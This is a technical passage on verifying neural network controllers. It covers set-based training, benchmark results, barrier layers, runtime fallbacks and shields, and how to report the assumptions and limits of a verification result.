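An ordinary loss evaluates trajectories from individual states. Set-based training instead computes bounds on the network's output over a small set around each training state, and includes the size of these bounds in the loss. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced a version with zonotopes. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to controllers. For each training state, their method does the following:

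1. Surround the state with a box of radius ε, which represents the largest expected error in the measured state.
2. Compute a zonotope that contains every command the network can give in this box.
3. Adjust the weights so that the command at the centre of the zonotope earns more reward and the zonotope becomes smaller.

Reinforcement learning also needs a second network, the critic, which predicts future rewards. When the method trains the critic on sets too, the loss for a target value y is

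½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(d)

where c is the centre of the output set, d is its width and η is a weight chosen by the designer. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second favours small sets.

In the example controller, the command at x = 0.602 is the same as it would be without the spike, so ordinary training does not detect the spike there. But a box of radius 0.001 around this state includes the top of the spike, so the set of commands is at least 1 wide, compared with 0.001 without the spike. With 1,000 uniform samples, each surrounded by such a box, the chance that at least one box overlaps the spike is 98%. The chance that at least one sample has a non-zero ordinary loss is 33%.

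On several control tasks, the set-trained controllers passed verification with state errors up to nine times as large as those for conventionally trained controllers. Wendl and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which looks for one harmful error at a time. It made controllers more robust against the attack used in training, but did not improve the worst-case performance that a verifier could prove.

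Set-based training takes longer than ordinary training. On a navigation task, ten epochs took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, or 12.4 seconds when the critic also processed sets. Set-trained controllers also tend to be more cautious. A quadrotor that moves only vertically reached its goal more slowly with one, and they can do worse than ordinary controllers when the state errors are small or zero.

Small output sets do not prove that the commands are correct. A controller that always outputs zero has the smallest possible set but may never reach its goal. Wendl and colleagues therefore state that verification is still necessary.

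A set-based loss can contribute to a proof if it bounds the specification itself. If boxes cover the whole initial set and a sound method shows that robustness is positive on every box, these bounds prove that the specification holds from every initial state. The same idea works for a certificate's conditions, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses set-based calculations to train and verify a barrier function at the same time. The competition tool immrax can compute gradients through its whole reachability analysis, so designers can also use it to train a network on the reachable sets of the closed loop.

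### The navigation benchmark

The closed-loop competition includes a benchmark designed to test whether training can make verification easier. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and must be in a goal region around the origin at the end. Two networks of the same size control it, one trained conventionally and the other with sets. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

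| Tool | Conventional training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 pieces) | 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s (225 pieces) |

CORA and CROWN-Reach verified that both controllers were safe. The benefit of set-based training here was that the proof took much less computation, mainly because the initial set needed less splitting. CORA could verify the conventional controller only by splitting the set repeatedly.

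CORA became about 180 times faster and CROWN-Reach 6 times faster, possibly because the training shrinks zonotopes, which are closely related to the sets CORA uses. Other tools also benefit. In similar tests by Wendl and colleagues, NNV verified only the set-trained controller, although it needed 32 minutes.

The benchmark compares only one pair of networks on one task, so it does not show how large the gain would be for other networks or tasks. The competition results also do not show whether the set-trained robot moves less efficiently.

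### Building the constraint into the controller

A designer can also add a layer that corrects the network's commands before the plant receives them. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) uses a final layer that solves a small optimisation problem at every time step. The earlier layers propose a command, and the final layer chooses the closest command that satisfies a list of barrier conditions.

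To enforce "eventually reach the goal", the layer keeps the state in a region that shrinks to the goal by the deadline. Suppose a robot on a line follows dx/dt = u, starts at x = 6 and must come within 1 metre of the origin within 10 seconds. A suitable barrier is

b(x, t) = 1 − |x| + 6 − 0.6t

Keeping b at or above zero keeps |x| at or below 7 − 0.6t, a limit that falls from 7 to 1 over the 10 seconds. (The sign convention is the opposite of the one used for barrier functions in the previous section.) The final layer enforces

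db/dt ≥ −p·b,  with p > 0

which lets b approach zero but not cross it. Training adjusts p and the rate at which the region shrinks, along with the rest of the network.

In the experiment, a robot had to visit two regions in order and avoid two obstacles. The controller with the barrier layer had positive average robustness from the first training iteration, whereas a network without the layer took about 150 iterations to get there. The controller with the layer also had higher average robustness after training.

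The guarantee requires that the designer know the plant's equations and that the command enter them linearly. As in the 2025 BarrierNet method mentioned earlier, the formula cannot contain "or", "until" or nested temporal operators. Any region that the system has to reach, or has to start avoiding later, must be circular.

The optimisation problem also needs a solution at every step. Liu and colleagues assume that some permitted command signal satisfies the formula from every initial state, but that doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the robot on the line has a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. At full speed it reaches x = 1 after exactly 10 seconds, so it can satisfy the formula. On this trajectory b = 1 − 0.1t, and with p = 1 the barrier condition is u ≤ b − 0.6. After 9 seconds, the condition requires a speed above 0.5, so no permitted command satisfies it. The paper's optimisation problem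 omits command limits, and its experiment assumes there are none.

Several barriers can also conflict. Liu and colleagues add constraints that make each pair of allowed regions overlap, but all the regions together may still not share a point. For example, three discs with radius 1.1, centred at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, overlap in pairs but have no point in common, so a robot that had to stay in all three at once would have no valid position.

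The guarantee also doesn't cover the time between control steps. Suppose a robot is 0.1 metres from a wall and the barrier condition limits its speed to 20 times the distance, so it may move at 2 metres per second. If the condition applied continuously, the robot would slow down as it approached. But if the controller holds the command for 0.1 seconds, which is long enough to travel 0.2 metres, the robot hits the wall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

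When the plant's equations are unknown, the barrier conditions have to use a learned model. In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta train such a model and account for its uncertainty. Because the model can still be wrong, they stop the run if a barrier value becomes negative. By then the state has left the allowed region, so the designer should leave a margin between that region and any real danger.

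### Searching for a backup plan at runtime

Meng and Fan give their controller a backup policy for states in which the network fails. At each step, a monitor checks whether the network's predicted trajectory satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the program does the following:

1. Divide the range of each command into a grid of L values and try all the grid values for the next step.
2. Let the network complete each of these trajectories.
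3. If a trajectory satisfies the formula, execute the first command of the one with the highest robustness.
4. Otherwise, look for a trajectory that satisfies at least the safety part of the formula. If there is none, use the grid for one more step and repeat, up to the full planning horizon.
5. If the search still fails, choose the trajectory that stays safe for longest.

With the backup policy, every run in the ship test with changed obstacles was safe. If that test used 20 trajectories, like the standard ship tests, the result supports a safety rate of at least 86%. The backup policy slows the controller, but the controller was still three times as fast as the classical planners.

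Meng and Fan also prove a theorem about the search. It assumes that a satisfying plan exists and still works if every command changes by up to δ. It also assumes that each command in this plan is uniformly distributed over its permitted range. For a single command with a range of width R and a plan of T steps, the search then succeeds with a probability of at least

min(1, (2δ(L − 2)/R)^T)

Each grid value covers an interval of width 2δ, so the fraction is roughly the share of the range that the grid covers. With L = 12, δ = 0.05 and R = 2, the share is one half. For a plan of 10 steps, the theorem guarantees only a 0.5¹⁰ probability of success, or about 0.1%. A full search would also have to examine 12¹⁰ plans, or about 62 billion.

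For several commands, the theorem multiplies the shares without capping each at 1, so the result can be too high. With the same L and δ, suppose one command's range has width 0.5 and another's has width 4. Their shares are 2 and 0.25, so the formula gives 0.5 for each step, even though the grid covers only about 28% of the second range and extra coverage of the first can't make up for this.

Even with this corrected, the theorem doesn't give the rate at which the deployed controller violates its specification. Its probability refers only to where a good plan might lie on the grid. The theorem also doesn't cover states from which no satisfying plan exists, such as those in the losing set, and it applies to a single search, whereas the controller replans after executing the first command of each plan.

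### Switching to a verified controller

A stronger design lets the network act only while a verified controller can still complete the task. Before each step, a program checks whether the verified controller could take over from every state the network's command could lead to. If so, the program accepts the command. Otherwise, the verified controller acts instead. Researchers often use the term "shield" for a filter that corrects unsafe commands.

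The example controller can use the linear controller u = −0.5x as its fallback. This controller halves the state at each step, so from x at step k it reaches x/2^(5−k) at step 5. If the state has not yet reached 0.2, the fallback can still satisfy the specification from these states:

| Step k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted state | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

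From x = 0.601 at step 0, the network's command would move the state to 1.3005, which is above 1.2, so the program uses the fallback and the state moves to 0.3005. At the resting point near 0.6003, the program accepts the network's command for three steps. At step 3, staying there would exceed the limit of 0.4 for step 4, so the fallback moves the state to about 0.3002. One more halving brings it below 0.2 by the deadline. Once the state has reached 0.2, the program only has to keep it at or below 1.2.

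A shield that only blocked states above 1.2 would leave the resting points in place, like the capped controller in the section on falsification. The permitted sets must account for the deadline as well as immediate safety. For a more complex formula, the program must also track which parts of the task are complete.

Let S_k be the set of permitted states at step k. The switching system satisfies the specification from every initial state if the designer can prove the following:

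- The initial set lies inside S_0.
- From every state in S_k, the fallback leads to a state in S_(k+1) for every disturbance, without breaking a safety limit during the step.
- The check accepts a command only if it has the same effect, also allowing for errors in the measured state.
- Every trajectory that stays in the permitted sets until the end of the horizon satisfies the formula.

By induction, the state then stays in the permitted sets whichever controller acts. The proof uses no information about the network, so it holds even if the network is too large for any verifier. The fallback also has to be ready in time, because a command that arrives one step late may be applied when the state is already outside the permitted set.

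The main limitation is that the designer needs a verified fallback with large enough permitted sets, which may be as hard to find for complex plants as a verifiable network. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact losing sets cannot be computed for some classes of systems. The switch doesn't need them, because it can use any smaller permitted set in which the fallback is verified. But if the permitted sets are small, the fallback will often override the network, and most of the benefit of training it is lost.

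## What a verification result covers and how to report it

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical model. Whether the real system also meets its specification depends on how well the model, the initial set and the formula match reality, and on whether the verifier works correctly. Readers can't judge any of this from the word "verified" in a results table, so engineers should check each condition and report it with the result.

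### Initial set and horizon

The table compares the three reduced initial sets, mentioned in earlier sections, for which Sasaki and colleagues report proofs.

| Benchmark | Tool | Range proved | Share of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1% of the width in all six uncertain coordinates | one trillionth |
| Pole on a cart | CORA | 40% of the width in all four coordinates | 2.6% |
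| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | half the width in two of four coordinates | 25% |

The quadrotor proof covers starting positions within 4 millimetres of the nominal point in each direction, and few operators could place a drone that precisely. Such proofs also appear differently in the results tables. CORA's table marks the cart-pole benchmark as verified, with an asterisk, whereas JuliaReach's lists the other two benchmarks as unknown.

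The horizon can end before the most important part of a task. The docking specification limits the spacecraft's speed for 40 seconds. A spacecraft that starts at the nearest corner, 99 metres away, and obeys the limit is still more than 80 metres from its target after 40 seconds. Even a proof for the full initial set would therefore not cover the docking.

### Disturbances and timing

A proof covers only the disturbances in the model. In the collision avoidance benchmark, for example, a proof for one pilot strategy didn't apply to another. A proof may also assume that a disturbance stays constant over time. The model car's acceleration has an unknown error of at most 0.0001, which JuliaReach treats as an unknown constant. This probably matters little for such a small error, but it can matter a lot in other systems.

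Suppose a closed loop follows x(k+1) = −0.9x(k) + w(k), where w is a disturbance, and x starts at 0 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If w is constant and at most 0.1 in size, x never exceeds 0.1 in size. If w alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, each disturbance adds to the effect of the earlier ones, and x leaves the permitted range at step 7.

How often the controller updates can also change the verification result. In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 and must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second. The controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this closed loop. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous feedback and found a violation, because a pendulum starting from the upper corner of the initial set was still above 1 at 0.5 seconds. The results concern different closed loops, so they don't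 contradict each other.

Continuous feedback can perform worse than a held command, even on a simple plant. Suppose dx/dt = u and u = −x, with x = 1 at the start, and x must be at most 0.55 after 0.5 seconds. A controller that holds its first command for the whole 0.5 seconds brings x down to 0.5. With continuous feedback, the command weakens as x falls, so x only reaches 0.61, which is above the limit. An engineer should therefore verify the controller with the timing it uses in practice, including any delay.

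Proofs in discrete time also don't cover the motion between steps. Suppose a robot moves 1 metre per step and a wall stands between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The robot can be at 0 at one step and at 1 at the next, so it drives through the wall even though neither position touches it. A robot with top speed v and control period T is never more than vT/2 from its position at the nearest step, which is 0.5 metres here. Enlarging every obstacle by this distance before verification means the proof also rules out collisions between steps.

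### Errors in the plant model

Every plant model is an approximation, and some are neural networks trained on recorded data. A proof about the model applies to the real plant only if the two stay close enough. Let ε be the largest distance between the real trajectory and the model's trajectory at any step. Then

ρ(real) ≥ ρ(model) − L·ε

where L is the most that any predicate changes per unit of distance. For a predicate such as x ≤ 1.2, L is 1. The inequality holds because shifting every input of a minimum or maximum by at most some amount shifts its output by no more than that amount. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives a more general version, with H·ε^γ in place of L·ε for constants H and γ.

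If the lowest robustness over the initial set is greater than L·ε, every real trajectory satisfies the specification. This makes robustness more useful than a yes/no answer. In the 2023 tests by Hashemi and colleagues, one learned plant had a lowest robustness of 0.00576 over 50 steps. With L = 1 and a trajectory error of 0.006, that result would no longer guarantee that the real plant satisfies the specification.

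Engineers usually measure the error of a single prediction, but the inequality needs the error of a whole trajectory. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most e and the closed loop multiplies distances by at most a per step. After K steps,

ε ≤ e·(1 + a + a² + ... + a^(K−1))

For e = 0.001 and 50 steps, this gives 0.002 if a = 0.5, 0.05 if a = 1, and 1.16 if a = 1.1. The linear controller from the first worked example halves distances, so its trajectory error stays below 2e. Its lowest robustness is 0.16875, so it still satisfies the specification with prediction errors of up to 0.084 per step.

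Many reachability tools return only a verdict, without a robustness value, but the designer can build the margin into the formula. *Event-Triggered Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) shrinks every region the system must visit by ε and enlarges every region it must avoid by ε. If a trajectory satisfies this stricter formula, every trajectory within ε of it satisfies the original. In the navigation benchmark with ε = 0.1, the goal would shrink from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.4, 0.4] in each direction, and the obstacle would grow from [1, 2] to [0.9, 2.1].

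Another option is to add the model error to the plant as a disturbance, so that the reachable sets already include it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this approach as circular, because the error bound has to hold wherever the real system goes, but finding out where it goes requires an error bound. An engineer can start with a large region, bound the error there, compute the reachable sets with that bound and check that they stay inside the region.

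For a learned model, the error bound usually comes from data, so the final result is statistical. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a network to predict the plant's next state and uses conformal prediction to estimate the prediction error. The reachability analysis includes this error and shows that the system is likely to stay safe over the horizon, at a confidence level the designer chooses.

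*Bridging Dimensions* (2023) uses the same idea for controllers with too many inputs to verify directly. It trains a smaller controller to imitate the original, computes reachable sets for the smaller one, and enlarges them by a statistical bound on the difference between the two controllers. A "verified" result from either method therefore comes with a confidence level, which a report should state.

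Engineers can also try to refute a claimed error bound. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) presents a method that runs the model and the real implementation side by side and searches for inputs that make their behavior differ too much. The comparison allows small differences in timing as well as in value. The inequality above compares trajectories at the same step, so it doesn't cover timing shifts, and a system that arrives slightly later than the model may miss a deadline.

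A designer who doesn't know the model error can still report how much error the proof tolerates. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) defines the robustness of a controller as the largest deviation of the plant for which every trajectory still satisfies the formula. The designer can find a lower bound on this robustness by repeating the proof with wider and wider ranges for uncertain quantities such as mass or friction.

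### Errors in the measured state

Most proofs assume that the controller reads the exact state, but a real controller relies on sensors, which have errors. The specification may still hold if the errors are small. For example, if the linear controller reads x with an error of up to 0.1, each command is off by up to 0.05, and together these errors shift the trajectory by less than 0.1. This is smaller than the robustness of 0.16875, so the trajectory still satisfies the specification.

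Camera-based control is harder because a network has to estimate the state from images. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the estimation error can take any value within fixed bounds at every moment. They then compute the set of states from which such errors could cause a failure.

In Lin and colleagues' first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that contain a given share of them. They could verify that the aircraft stays safe from its starting state with bounds that contain up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%,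 the same controller was no longer safe, although other settings of its two gains were still safe.

The error was within the bounds for 99.68% of images, but the proof requires it to stay within them for the whole run. If the camera took ten images per second and their errors were independent, all 200 errors in a 20-second run would be within the bounds about 53% of the time. The proof would not cover the other runs, though they might still succeed, since one bad estimate may do little harm. It also would not cover a real camera whose errors are larger than those in the simulator.

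The second test shows that random sampling can be a poor approximation of the worst case. A rover navigates around obstacles in the dark, and its position error grows with time. For a controller that plans by optimisation, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random estimation errors from every point on a grid of states. The simulations missed many states from which some sequence of errors leads to a collision. The results had settled after 1,000 runs per point, so a stable estimate did not mean that the simulations had found all the unsafe states.

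In a simpler version of the rover task with a neural network controller, the tool NNV computed unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the new method. However, the new method uses a grid-based solver, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the solver's numerical error.

### Bugs and rounding in the verifier

A verification method can be sound in theory while its implementation has a bug. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such bugs using 26 networks trained to have hidden counterexamples. Each network gives a wrong answer at chosen inputs but resists the usual attacks elsewhere. If a verifier reports that it has proved a property with a known counterexample, the verifier has a bug.

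In two networks with average pooling, a layer type common in image processing, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly verified all ten properties with hidden counterexamples when they split on the units' signs. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use to compute bounds. It treated the pooling window as always moving by its own width, which was not true for these networks. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2025 competition for network verifiers adopted the benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any claimed proof on it likely indicates a bug.

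CROWN-Reach also builds on auto_LiRPA. Fully connected controllers have no pooling layers, so this bug would not affect them. But two tools that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. For an important proof, an engineer should repeat the analysis with a tool that has separate code, such as CORA or JuliaReach.

A correct proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because rounding makes the deployed network's outputs depend on the precision and order of its calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show this in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and none of the verifiers they tested covered every such case.

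### Whether the formula says what was meant

A proof of the wrong formula can be perfectly correct. Three of the 2026 benchmarks show how easily a written requirement can go wrong:

- **Attitude control.** The text requires the system to avoid an unsafe set, and then states that the goal is to show that this specification "does not hold". This may explain the conflicting results for immrax on this benchmark.
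- **Collision avoidance.** One piece of advice to the pilot is "Climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. The intended unit is probably feet per minute. The difference matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies. From a descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft reaches a climb of 1,500 feet per minute within six seconds, but it never gets near 1,500 feet per second.
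- **Quadrotor.** The drone must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, with a horizon of 5 seconds. If this means "enter the range at some time up to 5 seconds and stay until 5 seconds", a drone that passes through the range at exactly 5 seconds satisfies it. To require hovering, the designer has to say from when, for example "always[4,5] altitude in [0.94, 1.06]".

The competition describes its specifications in a plain text file, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format would help. It would remove ambiguity, but a formula could still fail to match the designer's intention. A simple way to check is to draw a few trajectories by hand, some acceptable and some not, and compute the robustness of each. If an unacceptable trajectory has positive robustness, the formula is wrong.

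### Tests on detailed simulators and hardware

A satisfaction rate measured on hardware can cover effects the proof's model leaves out, such as friction, delays, sensor noise and rounding. If 300 independent hardware runs all satisfy the specification, the satisfaction probability under those test conditions is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. The engineer doesn't need to know the plant's equations to make this claim. A detailed simulator allows many more runs but includes only the effects its developers modelled.

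Hardware tests can also show that a proof doesn't apply to the real system. If a run starts inside the proved initial set and violates the specification within the horizon, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. To find out which, engineers should record the quantities that the proof bounds: the error of the model's predictions, the error of the state estimates, the size of the disturbances and the time between commands. These records can also reveal a false assumption before it causes a failure. If the proof assumes a delay of at most 20 milliseconds between commands and the log contains delays of 35 milliseconds, the proof doesn't apply to those runs, even if they satisfied the specification.

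### A reporting template

A report on a measured rate should let a reader repeat the test and compute the interval. The example below uses the example controller with its original spike.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Controller version | linear controller with a spike factor of 1000, weights frozen before the test |
| Plant | x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), simulated in double precision |
| Specification | always x ≤ 1.2 and eventually x ≤ 0.2, within steps 0 to 5 |
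| Distribution | x(0) uniform on [0, 1], no disturbance, exact measurement |
| Runs | 1,000, fixed in advance, none used for training or selection |
| Failures | 0 |
| Interval | satisfaction probability at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence |
| Worst robustness | 0.150, from x(0) = 0.6005 |

The last row is useful even though no run failed. Most initial states near 0.6 have a robustness of about 0.18, so a robustness of 0.150 at 0.6005 would give the engineer a reason to search there.

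A report of a proof should state the sets, the model and all the proof's assumptions. This example describes JuliaReach's result for spacecraft docking.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Result | verified for a reduced initial set, unknown for the full one |
| Controller | two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, one command per second |
| Plant model | linear equations of relative motion, mass 12 kg, no disturbance |
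| Initial set proved | both positions in [70, 106], both velocities in [−0.14, 0.14] |
| Share of the required set | 25% of the volume |
| Specification | speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance |
| Horizon | 40 seconds, including the motion between commands |
| Tool and settings | JuliaReach, tolerance 0.5, expansion orders 3 in time and 1 in space |
| Time and hardware | 7 seconds on an AMD EPYC 7742 processor |
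| Remaining assumptions | exact state measurement, commands on time and executed exactly, linear model accurate enough, no bug in the tool |

The plant equations are a first-order approximation of the real motion. Neither the competition report nor this table gives a bound on that error, so the proof alone doesn't show how a real spacecraft would behave.

### Proving part of the initial set and sampling the rest

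If a tool can prove only part of the initial set, an engineer can estimate the risk in the remainder by sampling. Let s be the probability that the system starts in the proved part, and let q be the probability of a violation if it starts elsewhere. The proved part contributes no violations, so

P(violation) = (1 − s)·q

The engineer draws initial states from the intended distribution and simulates only those outside the proved part. If 1,000 such runs all satisfy the specification, the probability q of a violation from a state outside the proved part is at most 0.30% with 95% confidence. The table shows the resulting bound on the overall probability of violation, assuming uniformly distributed initial states and, in each case, 1,000 hypothetical runs without a violation.

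| Closed loop | Share proved | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any system without a proof | 0 | 0.30% |
| Pole on a cart | 2.6% | 0.29% |
| Spacecraft docking | 25% | 0.22% |
| Example controller with its next state capped at 1.1 | 99.8% | 0.0006% |

The partial proof hardly helps for the first two benchmarks but makes a large difference for the capped example controller, where only the two intervals that contain the spike remain unproved. Sampling alone would need about 500,000 runs without a violation to support the same bound.

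Concentrating the runs in the unproved intervals also makes violations easier to find. For the original example controller, a uniform test needs about 14,900 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Within the two unproved intervals, about one state in ten fails, so 29 runs there give the same chance.

The share s is a probability, which can differ greatly from the share of the volume. If 90% of docking manoeuvres started with velocities in the proved range, s would be 0.9 and the bound would fall from 0.22% to 0.03%. Using the lower bound requires good evidence about how real manoeuvres start.

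The proof and the simulations must also use the same closed loop. If the engineer samples the remainder on a more detailed simulator, the proof for the other part still covers only the simpler model, so it no longer makes the term for that part zero. The engineer then needs either a robustness margin large enough to absorb the difference between the models or test runs from the proved part as well.
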